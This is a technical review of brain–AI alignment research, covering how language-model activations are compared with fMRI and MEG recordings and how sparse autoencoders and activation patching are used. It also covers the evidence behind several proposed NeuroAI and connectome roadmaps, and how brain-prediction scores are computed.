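# Brain–AI alignment through mechanistic interpretability: the roadmap and the evidence for it

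## What is compared: brain recordings and model activations

Brain–AI alignment is similarity between the representations and computations of an artificial neural network and those of a brain. Researchers usually test for it by giving people and a model the same material, such as a set of sentences, and measuring how well the model's internal activity predicts the brain recordings, or the reverse. Several recent papers propose to strengthen this comparison with mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal features and computations produce a neural network's outputs.

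*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) illustrates how brain recordings are generally compared with model activations. It used recordings of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-field (7-tesla) scanner. The same sentences were passed through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For each sentence, the scanner produced one number for every small volume of brain tissue, and the chosen layer of the model produced 2,304 numbers. A regression, called an encoding model, then predicted the brain's numbers from the language model's. If such a regression also makes successful predictions for sentences it was not fitted on, what does that show about the brain or the language model?

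A model's activations may predict brain responses for reasons that have little to do with how the brain works. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches, but a painkiller would remove the headaches without affecting the relief, so the headaches don't cause it. On the view the essay describes, causal relations are the predictive ones that survive such interventions, and finding the mechanism requires measuring and manipulating the system's parts. In *Linguistics and human brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat predictive success as evidence that a language model captures dimensions relevant to human language processing, but they ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before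 anyone claims a common mechanism.

A claim that a brain and a model are alike must also specify a level of description. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. In the paper's example, two cash registers can agree on every total while one works in decimal and the other in binary, and either could be mechanical or electronic. Brain–AI alignment mostly concerns the representations and steps, since nobody expects chips to physically resemble neurons. Matching behaviour doesn't show that two systems share those representations and steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to do modular addition (addition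 that wraps round, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, where a person might simply carry digits.

### Brain–AI alignment and value alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" nearly always means value alignment, which is when an AI system acts in accordance with human values and intentions. This differs from a match between model activations and brain recordings, and a model could have either property without the other. For example, a model's representation of lying could match a human brain's in every detail, separating lies from honest mistakes where people do. The match would not determine whether the model lies, because honest people and practised liars both have such a representation. Recordings of people listening to sentences are no better a guide to conduct, since a listener can follow the story of a theft without approving of it.

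The implication also fails in the other direction, since a pocket calculator does what its owner wants with internals that resemble nothing in the owner's brain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, draws a related distinction. An engineer who finds the circuit behind a model's refusals can audit or change those refusals, but the circuit does not determine what the model should value. Comparing the model with a brain does not answer that question either. The claim that brain-like models are safer therefore needs a separate argument.

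### What brain recordings measure

Common brain recording techniques trade spatial resolution against temporal resolution, and the ones that do well at both require surgery. The resolutions below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Technique | What it records | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen | Millimetres | Seconds |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electric fields at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
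| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Electrical potentials on the brain's surface | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| Stereo-EEG (SEEG) | Electrical potentials inside the brain | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |

fMRI reaches neurons only by way of the blood. Active neurons use oxygen, and the vessels respond with more oxygenated blood than the neurons need, so the local amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. That molecule disturbs a magnetic field and its oxygenated form does not, which is why the scanner can pick up the change. The signal typically peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons become active, as Zhang and colleagues report. A speaker gets through a dozen words or more in that time, and the responses to all of them run together. Lepori and colleagues worked with one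 value per sentence for each place in the brain, which avoids the problem at the price of any information about single words.

The unit of an fMRI recording is the voxel, a small volume of tissue whose combined activity is a single data point. Lepori and colleagues estimate that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives one to two million "neurons and other cells" for a voxel of about a cubic millimetre. The second count is higher partly because it includes cells that are not neurons, but by either count a voxel is an average over a very large population.

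This pooling limits every fMRI-based claim that a brain and a model share a feature. If a voxel contains many neurons that respond to any mention of a person and a few that respond only to cooks, the large group changes the voxel's total signal whenever a sentence mentions a person, but the small group's contribution may be too small to detect above the noise. A model feature for "person" will then predict the voxel's signal and a feature for "cook" will not, even though the voxel contains neurons for both. Lepori and colleagues raise this possibility about their own finding that the more general features of a language model predict voxels best. Better scanners would help only up to a point, because measurements that depend on blood cannot resolve anything finer than the unit of neurons and small vessels that regulates its supply. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize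 Stroke Recovery* puts this unit at hundreds of microns, many times the width of a neuron's cell body. Most studies use voxels of several millimetres, according to the same review.

MEG measures the weak magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in neurons that fire together. It can track a response millisecond by millisecond, and because the fields pass through the skull with little distortion, it can locate the response more accurately than EEG can. The location is still an estimate, because many different arrangements of current inside the head would produce the same field outside. MEG picks up currents in the folds of the cortex well, but it is largely insensitive to those on the crowns between the folds and to structures deep in the brain.

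Electrodes on or in the brain avoid most of these difficulties. Surgeons place them in patients with epilepsy or a brain tumour, as grids on the surface (ECoG) or thin probes in the depths (SEEG), and choose the locations according to the patient's treatment. Language studies use surface grids more often, partly because they cover more of the cortex, according to *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics*. Both kinds of recording are more precise than those made from outside the head, but they cover less of the brain and never come from healthy volunteers. Microelectrodes can record the spikes of single neurons, though such recordings are still rare in language research.

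### What a model makes available

Most of the language models in these comparisons are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for its state when it enters layer $\ell$. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, the layer makes two additions:

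$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the numbers at each token separately. Because both modules add their outputs to the residual stream, the stream at any layer equals the original input plus all their outputs so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

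A model's activations are the numbers its units take while it processes an input. They are a far better record than any brain scan, because a researcher can read all of them, at every layer, and get practically the same values again from the same sentence. A researcher can also overwrite any of them to see what happens. But activations are hard to interpret. The design of the residual stream gives its individual units no special role, and one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation that matters. Predicting a voxel well from 2,304 activations does not, by itself, show which property of the sentences made the prediction possible.

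### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activation space. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with that concept. If features are directions, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength for a given input.

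Single units rarely correspond to single features. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which one unit responds to several kinds of feature, both in artificial networks and in animals' brains, so recording from single neurons would not solve the problem. One explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units.

A layer with only two units can represent three features, "people", "scenery" and "questions", by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spread evenly round a circle. A sentence about people, at strength 2, produces the activation (2, 0). The first unit takes part in all three features, with a positive value for people and a negative one for the other two. This arrangement, called superposition, can prevent some standard measures of similarity from detecting features that a brain and a model share. Superposition in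 large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which units responded to unrelated things even though the network had enough units for every feature.

The usual tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

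$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned tables of weights, and $b_{\text{in}}$ is a learned offset. The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

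averaged over the activations from a large body of text. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, so that each active feature costs something, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Designers usually hold the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column, without making the description any sparser.

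In the two-unit example, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of an activation with each of the three directions, with no offset. For (2, 0) the results are 2, −1 and −1. The negative values are set to zero, leaving "people" at strength 2, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0), so the loss is just the penalty, $2\lambda$. A sentence about both people and scenery, each at strength 2, gives the activation (1, 1.73). The encoder finds the right two features but puts each at strength 1, so the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the original activation, with a squared error of 1. Features that share units interfere, so the scheme works best when few are active together.

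Real autoencoders are much larger. Lepori and colleagues used autoencoders that turn the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation vector into either about 16,400 or 32,000 features. People or automated pipelines then label a feature by examining the text passages that activate it most.

The features depend on the autoencoder's training run as well as on the model. Autoencoders that start from different random values can learn substantially different features from the same data. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur, though common and clear ones are more stable. A feature can also fail to respond where it should. One for words that begin with "s" may not activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. If a feature predicts a voxel but is missing from the next run, the model's activations still contain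 the information that predicted the voxel. But the feature was only one of several ways to describe that information, so it is a poor basis for saying that the brain has the same feature.

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters to what the model does. A researcher runs the model on an input, replaces one internal activation with a value from a different run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and observes the output. With the prompt "The capital of France is", one might replace the activation at "France" with the activation at "Italy" from a matching sentence. If the model's preference for "Paris" drops, that activation helped to produce it. In symbols, the effect of a component $S$ on input $x$ is

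$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ a score such as the preference for "Paris", and $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement. Nobody can overwrite the activity of a voxel in this way, so causal evidence is much easier to get about the model than about the brain.

### Where the two lines of work come from

The current way of comparing deep networks with brains comes from vision research. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the higher visual cortex of monkeys, although nobody had fitted the networks' internal weights to brain data. Networks that were better at the task also tended to predict the neurons better. In the same year, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte compared deep networks with both human and monkey visual cortex. This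 approach later led to Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. The approach had spread to language by 2018, when Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth used a language model to predict fMRI responses.

Mechanistic interpretability also began largely with vision. In 2020 Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme, which treated a network as a set of understandable features joined by its weights into understandable algorithms. They asked what researchers could learn by spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Researchers later turned to language models, and by mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The idea behind sparse autoencoders came partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and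 David Field broke natural images down into sparse components and found that these resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex.

The field has since learned to extract interpretable features, trace circuits for particular tasks and change a model's behaviour in targeted ways. Barez and colleagues consider this substantial progress, but the explanations are still incomplete. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. When researchers replaced every perceptron in an 18-layer model with a sparse, more readable substitute, the model's first choice of next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The field also lacks a common standard of evaluation, and most of the evidence about sparse autoencoders comes from two families of models, Llama and Gemma.

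Barez and colleagues are also cautious about whether separately trained networks end up alike. They find fair support for the view that similar computational patterns recur across models, but less for the stronger view that the representations themselves converge, because the similarity scores used as evidence for it have proved fragile. Brain–AI alignment requires convergence between systems that differ much more, a trained network and an evolved brain that researchers can observe only through averages and partial recordings.

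## The proposed roadmaps and the claims they depend on

Five recent proposals describe ways to combine research on brains with research on AI models. They range from a short magazine essay to a manuscript of about 100 pages, and only one includes a budget and yearly targets. They also have different criteria for success, so evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

### XAI2Brain

*XAI2Brain* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* in June, proposes a conceptual roadmap to brain–AI alignment. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people. Jiang and colleagues also want explanation methods to serve as a layer between a network's representations, the people who use the network, and neuroscience. Brain-inspired networks would yield interpretable models, neuroscientists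 would learn about the brain from those models, and their findings would shape the next networks.

The paper divides brain–AI alignment into three levels: representation, mechanism and interaction. It does not define each level, but an example suggests how they differ. A radiologist and a network that both look for tumours are alike in representation if the network's activations separate tumours from scar tissue where the radiologist does. They are alike in mechanism if they reach that separation by similar steps. The interaction level concerns whether the radiologist can follow the network's explanation and correct its mistakes. That would be useful, but it doesn't require likeness to a brain, since a network with internals completely unlike a brain's could have it if its explanations were good enough.

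Jiang and colleagues describe the likeness between brains and AI as "functional and informational" rather than structural. They sensibly repeat this caution throughout, but "functional" is an imprecise word. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* uses it for models that capture a system's most important behaviour, and reserves "mechanistic" for models that recreate the underlying implementation. A purely functional likeness in that sense would never reach the mechanism level of *XAI2Brain*, and Jiang and colleagues don't specify what would count as a match at that level. They conclude that the present evidence supports only a limited correspondence, at the level of functional representation.

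The paper is a narrative review with no new data. Its one table of results compares nine image classifiers on Caltech-101, a set of labelled photographs. SpinalNet is the most accurate, at 97.32 per cent, and has 132.6 million parameters. xDNN, a much more interpretable classifier that one of the paper's authors helped to develop, scores 94.31 per cent. The interpretability ratings are qualitative, and Jiang and colleagues call the whole comparison illustrative. It suggests that an interpretable classifier can come close to the accuracy of an opaque one on a small dataset, but it includes no brain data and so has no bearing on brains.

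The methods that *XAI2Brain* calls "layerwise mechanistic" are mostly not what interpretability researchers now mean by "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues describe a mechanism using a circuit, a part of the model's computation in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the information that flows between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise looks for components whose activations are causally responsible for a behaviour. *XAI2Brain* relies mainly on three older techniques. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output score backwards through the layers until each pixel has a score for its contribution. The resulting heatmap might highlight the ears in a photograph of a cat, but it wouldn't show which units detect ears or what the network would do if those units were switched off. Deconvolution projects internal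 activations back into image patterns and has much the same limitation. Deep belief networks are a type of model from 2006 and arguably not an interpretability method. Sparse autoencoders and activation patching don't appear in the paper, and superposition appears only in the abstract, as an open problem.

The paper also cites no direct test of how well a model's activations match brain recordings. Its closest citations are two reviews of the field, from 2015 and 2016, and a metric that uses a "neuro-AI interface" to evaluate image generators. Such tests were available. For example, *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) compared many language models with fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people's responses to 400 separate sentences. Some of the citations in *XAI2Brain* also don't match the claims they accompany. For the central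 statement that similarities between AI and brains are functional and informational, Jiang and colleagues cite a study of teamwork among surgeons and another on hearing disorders. For the claim that small changes in architecture can make AI more brain-like, they cite an article about why principles cannot guarantee ethical AI.

The roadmap in *XAI2Brain* has no milestones or order of work, and no result would count as its failure. It calls for falsifiable evaluation only in a passage on machine consciousness. The paper is therefore a statement of aims, and it provides no evidence that any model is aligned with a brain.

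### Two pathways between model and brain

The preprint *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* has a narrower aim, to find algorithms that deep networks and brains share. It proposes two pathways. In the Mechanism-to-Brain pathway, researchers work out how a model does something and use that to form a hypothesis about the brain. In the Brain-to-Mechanism pathway, they start from an existing correspondence between a model and a brain, then use interpretability to find the model components that might perform the same computation as the brain. Findings from each pathway limit what is plausible in the other. When the model and the brain data disagree, researchers revise both their analysis of the model and their hypothesis about the brain.

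Induction heads, a well-studied circuit in language models, can illustrate Mechanism-to-Brain. Suppose a story introduces a character called Marta Kowal and mentions "Marta" again forty sentences later. One attention component has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Kowal" is marked as preceded by "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, a later component uses that mark to attend to "Kowal" and makes it more likely as the next word.

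The corresponding hypothesis is that a listener's brain performs a similar lookup. If so, an MEG recording should contain activity typical of "Kowal" after the second "Marta" but before the speaker reaches the surname. The activity should be absent if the two names have never occurred together. A positive result would also fit other explanations, such as ordinary associative memory, so the researchers would need a prediction that distinguishes them from a lookup. The model can perform its lookup after a single pairing and across a long stretch of text. If the brain's response needed several pairings, or faded within a few sentences, the researchers would have to revise the hypothesis.

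They would also have to decide which brain mechanisms could carry out the computation. A transformer can use its stored activations for every earlier word, but a listener has no such record. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes how an algorithm comes to have implications for the hardware that runs it. For example, an algorithm that updates earlier representations might suggest recurrent connections, through which neurons feed activity back to one another. The article warns that many candidate mechanisms will always remain.

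Research on the retina has already raised the need for this pathway. Deep networks can reproduce the responses of sensory neurons well, but *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* asks whether scientists who build them are merely replacing one complex system with another and understanding neither. In this case, the question is whether the network produces its responses in the same way the retina does.

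### AI models as model organisms

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes an example of the Brain-to-Mechanism pathway from Toneva's own group. Language models trained only on written text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, so a regression could use information about letters in the model's activations to predict the auditory cortex's response to sounds. When the group located the model's information about word length and disrupted it, the ability to predict the auditory cortex vanished. The group had used interpretability to find the part of the model behind the correspondence, and that part was not doing what the auditory cortex does.

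The group caught this only because neuroscientists already know the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar region, the same sort of coincidence could be mistaken for a discovery. Toneva therefore argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models as model organisms rather than finished models of the brain. A pretrained language model, like a mouse or a fruit fly, has mechanisms that nobody chose, whereas researchers build a traditional computational model with the mechanism they want to test. They must first discover what the language model computes, and can then disturb particular mechanisms to learn which ones matter to its resemblance to the brain. If the resemblance is too weak to be useful, they can train the model further on brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook or watching a film, which Toneva calls "brain-tuning".

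The analogy with a mouse is limited. Biologists expect some findings in mice to carry over to people partly because the two species inherited much of their physiology from a common ancestor. A language model has no shared ancestry with the brain and is linked to it only by training on human text, so researchers have to establish each shared mechanism from scratch. Toneva concedes that brains and AI are built differently, that nobody has settled how to map one onto the other, and that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides.

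Laboratories also can't assume that the newest, most capable network is the best model organism for studying the brain. Vision networks once matched primate neural responses better as they improved at recognising images. According to *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), this trend has reversed as the networks reached or exceeded human accuracy, possibly because they now rely on different visual features from primates.

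### Proposals aimed at AI safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer, considering each one's likely effect on safety and its feasibility. It is written for neuroscientists who might contribute and funders who might pay. It favours copying particular properties of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, over copying the brain wholesale, because a faithful copy would also inherit people's tendencies to wage war and favour their own group.

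One of their proposals is to build "digital twins" of sensory systems, networks that predict how a sensory area will respond to new stimuli. Researchers would then reverse-engineer the twins to learn why small, deliberate changes to an image mislead AI systems so much more easily than people. Mineault and colleagues tested part of this idea in a simulation, in which a student network learned a simplified digit-recognition task from a robust artificial network that stood in for the brain. In the condition with the least data, the student classified 45 per cent of deliberately misleading images correctly when it learned only from the robust network's answers, and 62 per cent when it also had to match that network's internal activity. Training the student directly on misleading examples did better, at 68 per cent, and matching internal activity as well added at most about one percentage point.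 In a second test, with small photographs, noise in the internal activity reduced the benefit, and enough noise removed it. Brain recordings are noisy, and Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robustness is rather narrow. They still hope that a better understanding of the brain could inspire new methods.

Another proposal is to fine-tune AI models on brain recordings, which might show how a person reached a decision as well as what the decision was. Recordings cost much more than data on behaviour, but Mineault and colleagues think they could still be worth collecting if they provide information that behaviour doesn't, or more information for the money. Their benchmark is 10 bits per second, an estimate of the most that many kinds of visible behaviour convey. Implanted electrodes have reached about 13 bits per second in decoding speech, and fMRI about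 7 in decoding text. These rates measure how fast a decoder can recover a known target, such as a word, not how much a language model would learn from the recordings. When they wrote, Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear safety benefit from such fine-tuning, and the one attempt they cite with data on moral decisions had null results.

On interpretability, they suspect that AI researchers have already absorbed many of the useful methods of neuroscience. They see more room for neuroscience to borrow from AI, since tools for finding mechanisms are easier to develop in artificial networks. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes sparse autoencoders, a tool that suits both fields, which separate the overlapping responses of biological neurons into components that people can understand. Ba's group developed them before they became popular for language models.

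A shortage of data limits most of these plans. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons electrodes can record at once doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used in AI doubles every six to ten months.

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by two of the same authors, Marblestone and Payne, asks the US Congress for $150 million over five years to produce connectomes, complete wiring diagrams of a brain's cells and synapses, for five small mammals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals for their contrasting social lives. Structures deep in the mammalian brain issue reward signals that encourage bonding, play and care for the young, but no scientist has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Marblestone and Payne think such a map could serve as a reference design for the motivations of AI systems,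 which developers also train with reward signals.

Their proposal is the only one with yearly targets, so anyone could check whether the mapping had succeeded. In the first year, the project would release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. Data on a complete male mouse would follow in the second year. The project would then release labelled reward circuits with an online viewer for AI laboratories, followed by data on three further species, and the finished datasets in the final year.

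It would be much harder to tell whether the maps had helped AI. A connectome records which cells connect but not what they are doing at a given moment. As Mineault and colleagues describe it, even detailed brain simulation needs measurements of activity too. The plan covers the step from a vole's reward circuit to a training signal for a language model only with a public hackathon in the fourth year, where researchers would search the maps for useful sub-circuits.

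The two authors also have an interest in the outcome. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered the type of organisation they want Congress to fund, and Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) had already presented that technology as essential for more human-like AI. IFP's web page for *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* lists the project among those that still need people to build them.

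| Proposal | What it would deliver | Mainly for | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XAI2Brain* | A vocabulary of three levels and a survey of explanation methods | Researchers in explainable AI | None |
| *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* | Hypotheses about the algorithms brains use | Neuroscientists | None |
| Toneva | Models that researchers can disturb and tune to study cognition | Cognitive neuroscientists | None |
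| Mineault and colleagues | Feasibility assessments and lists of projects | Neuroscientists and safety funders | Seven years for the large projects |
| Marblestone and Payne | Five open connectomes, a viewer and an imaging facility | AI laboratories, drug researchers and chip designers | Yearly targets over five years |

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A roadmap that promises brain–AI alignment, and benefits from it, has to support four claims:

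1. The model predicts brain responses better than control features do.
2. The model and the brain share features.
3. They share a mechanism, at a stated level of detail.
4. The likeness affects the model's behaviour or its safety.

The two-pathway preprint and Toneva's proposal depend on the first three claims. The proposal by Mineault and colleagues also depends on the fourth. The connectome plan skips the comparison with existing models and depends on a variant of the fourth claim, that circuits borrowed from brains would make AI behave better.

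Suppose people in a scanner listen to stories that a language model also processes. To support the claim about prediction, an encoding model must predict the brain responses to new stories. It must also predict them better than a regression that uses only simple properties, such as word length and word rate. The match that Toneva's group found in the auditory cortex would fail this test.

A model that predicts brain activity might still work quite differently from the brain. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predicted brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. Some layers predicted it better than others, but these differences didn't match the pattern across layers of either surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word was, or the number of dimensions that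 the activations effectively occupied. This counts against the idea that the match arises because model and brain both predict words or compress information in the same way. Similar information about word meanings could be enough to produce it.

To claim a shared feature, researchers have to name a property, such as "edge of a river", and show that both systems represent it. Both should respond to "shore" and to the right kind of "bank", but not in the same way to a bank that lends money. The stories must also separate the property from what usually accompanies it. River scenes tend to mention water, so a voxel that seems to respond to river banks may be responding to water. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* makes the same point about faces. Natural images contain many correlated features, and surprisingly simple ones can make people and networks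 look similar on the surface, so the researchers defined the facial features themselves and tested whether people and networks used the same ones.

A claim about mechanism describes how each system uses "river" to reach the right sense of "bank". Researchers can trace this process in the model by patching, but they must also specify how much of it the brain is supposed to share. The claim could be only that context selects the meaning in both systems, or that both go through the same intermediate steps in the same order. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, treat the choice of a level of abstraction as part of the explanation and propose criteria for mapping a model onto a mechanism at that level.

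Finding a component that affects the output isn't enough to explain even the model itself. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises interpretability research for often stopping there, when a complete account would also describe what the components do and how they interact. Representational similarity analysis, a popular method for comparing models with brains, tests whether stimuli that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that such a match doesn't show whether the network works the way the brain does. Better evidence would come from measurements that would differ between rival mechanisms, such as the timing of the intermediate steps or the effect of disrupting one of them. Zhang and colleagues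 judge that the known similarities between language models and the brain largely reflect functional fitting.

Testing the claim about behaviour or safety requires an experiment that changes the model's likeness to the brain and measures how its behaviour changes. If a model handles "bank" better after training on brain recordings, the improvement may come from the extra training or from the stories themselves. A comparison model should therefore receive the same training with the recordings shuffled, so that they no longer match the stories. The brain-trained model should also be compared with the best alternative method. Mineault and colleagues object that most studies of brain-based robustness use ordinary networks for comparison, instead of networks trained to resist attack. The test also has to measure the benefit claimed in the roadmap, such as honesty.

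## Measuring how well a model predicts brain responses

The claim that a model predicts brain responses usually rests on an encoding model. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used encoding models. The steps are largely the same across studies, but each involves choices that can change the final score.

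### From a recording to a brain score

Researchers first choose the material and the brain recordings. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of nine people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The dataset has 3,737 time points for fitting the regression and 291 for testing it.

They then pass a transcript through the language model and save the activations for each word at every layer. Studies differ in how much earlier text they give the model with each word. Oota and colleagues allowed 20 words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* used the sentence containing the word, which averaged about 15 words. Longer contexts can improve predictions a great deal. *TRIBE* (2025), an encoding model that won a competition to predict people's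 brain responses to videos, kept improving as its text context grew, with no plateau at 1,024 words.

The next step is to account for timing, because the fMRI signal lags seconds behind the words. One method spreads each word's activations over the following seconds, using a standard curve for how the blood signal rises and falls. The other copies the activations at several delays, and the regression fits separate weights to each copy. With delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, a layer of 768 units gives 3,840 predictors for every time point. The cross-lingual study tried both methods on one layer and got similar maps of the brain.

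With that many predictors, an ordinary regression would fit the noise in the training data. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For voxel $v$, with activations $X$ and recorded signal $y_v$, the weights are

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_w \lVert y_v - Xw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_v\lVert w\rVert_2^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda_v I)^{-1}X^\top y_v$$

Researchers must choose the penalty $\lambda_v$ using only the training data. They fit the model on one part of those data with each of a range of values, then keep the value that best predicts the rest.

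The fitted weights then predict the voxel's response to material that played no part in the fitting, and the score is the correlation between prediction and recording:

$$r_v = \mathrm{corr}(X_{\text{test}}\hat{w}_v,\; y_v^{\text{test}})$$

The test data should be a continuous stretch, because neighbouring time points resemble each other. The cross-lingual study held out one ten-minute run at a time. The layer should also be chosen without using the test data, since the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) chose each vision model's layer using the training videos and reported its score on other videos.

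The last step corrects for noise. If a voxel's signal is the sum of a response to the stimulus and noise that differs at every repetition, the correlation between two repetitions, $\rho$, estimates the share of variance that comes from the stimulus. A perfect model of the response would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with a single recording, which is the noise ceiling $c_v$. The normalised score is $r_v / c_v$.

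For example, if two repetitions correlate at 0.36, the ceiling is 0.60. A model that reaches a raw correlation of 0.30 has a normalised score of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. It explains 0.30² = 0.09 of the total variance, which is 25 per cent of the explainable variance of 0.60² = 0.36. The 0.50 and the 25 per cent describe the same result, so readers comparing papers need to know which measure each paper reports.

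Many story datasets have no repetitions, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well other people's recordings predict each participant's. Oota and colleagues did this and dropped voxels with a ceiling below 0.05. Without such a cut-off, a voxel with a ceiling of 0.04 and a chance correlation of 0.03 would score 0.75. A model can exceed a ceiling based on other people, because their recordings contain noise and their brains differ. Höfling and colleagues found that the best vision models matched or beat brain-to-brain prediction in almost every visual region. A model can therefore reach 100 per cent of such a ceiling without fully accounting for the region.

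Statistically significant predictions still need this correction. In the cross-lingual study, predictions were reliably above zero across much of the brain in 112 people, but the highest average for any cortical network was a raw correlation of 0.038, or about 0.14 per cent of the variance. Noise must account for some of the shortfall, but we can't tell how much from a raw score.

### Other measures of similarity

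Regression can reweight and mix a model's activations freely. Other measures are stricter about what counts as a match.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher computes how dissimilar the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli are, usually as one minus their correlation, first in the model and then in the brain. The score is the correlation between the model's dissimilarities and the brain's, so there is no regression to fit. With 200 sentences, there are 19,900 pairs.

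Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) captures much the same relations between stimuli. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the model's and the brain's responses, with one row per stimulus and each column centred on zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

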